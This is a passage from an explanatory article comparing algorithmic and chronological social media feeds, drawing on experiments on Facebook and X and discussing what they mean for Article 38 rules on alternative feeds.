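Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 comment in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures during the experiment to limit misinformation around the election. The usual feed therefore contained less misinformation than at other times. The rise in untrustworthy content in the chronological feed might have been smaller if it had been compared with Meta's ordinary ranking.

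### X's algorithm leaves something behind

The second experiment, run on X in 2023, did find political effects, but only when users switched feeds in one direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

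People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, favourably. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change significantly. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable shift in opinion.

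The content of the feeds may explain this. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one showed about 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and it promoted conservative content. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect on whom people follow.

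The results on X are therefore more consistent with those from Facebook and Instagram than they first appear. The 2020 experiment only switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it for years, and switching it off on X had no clear political effect either. Although the 2020 experiment found no effect, Meta's algorithm may have influenced users' politics before then.

The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023, since the company has rebuilt its algorithm and other platforms promote different things. How the shift lasted is more relevant to Article 38, because any ranking that suggests accounts to follow can affect what users later see in a chronological feed.

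Chronological order can magnify the effect, because it gives more space to people who post often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm then leads them to follow ten activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists would account for 200 of the 300 posts in a day's chronological feed, despite being only ten of the 110 accounts. No company chose that proportion, but it might surprise a reader who switched feeds to avoid political campaigning.

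A chronological default for new users would take effect before an algorithm had influenced whom they followed. Article 38 only requires platforms to offer an alternative feed, which most people will find after years on the personalized one, if they find it at all. Platforms could help these users by listing the accounts they followed after a recommendation and letting them unfollow those accounts all at once. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires such a tool, and the experiment on X didn't test one.
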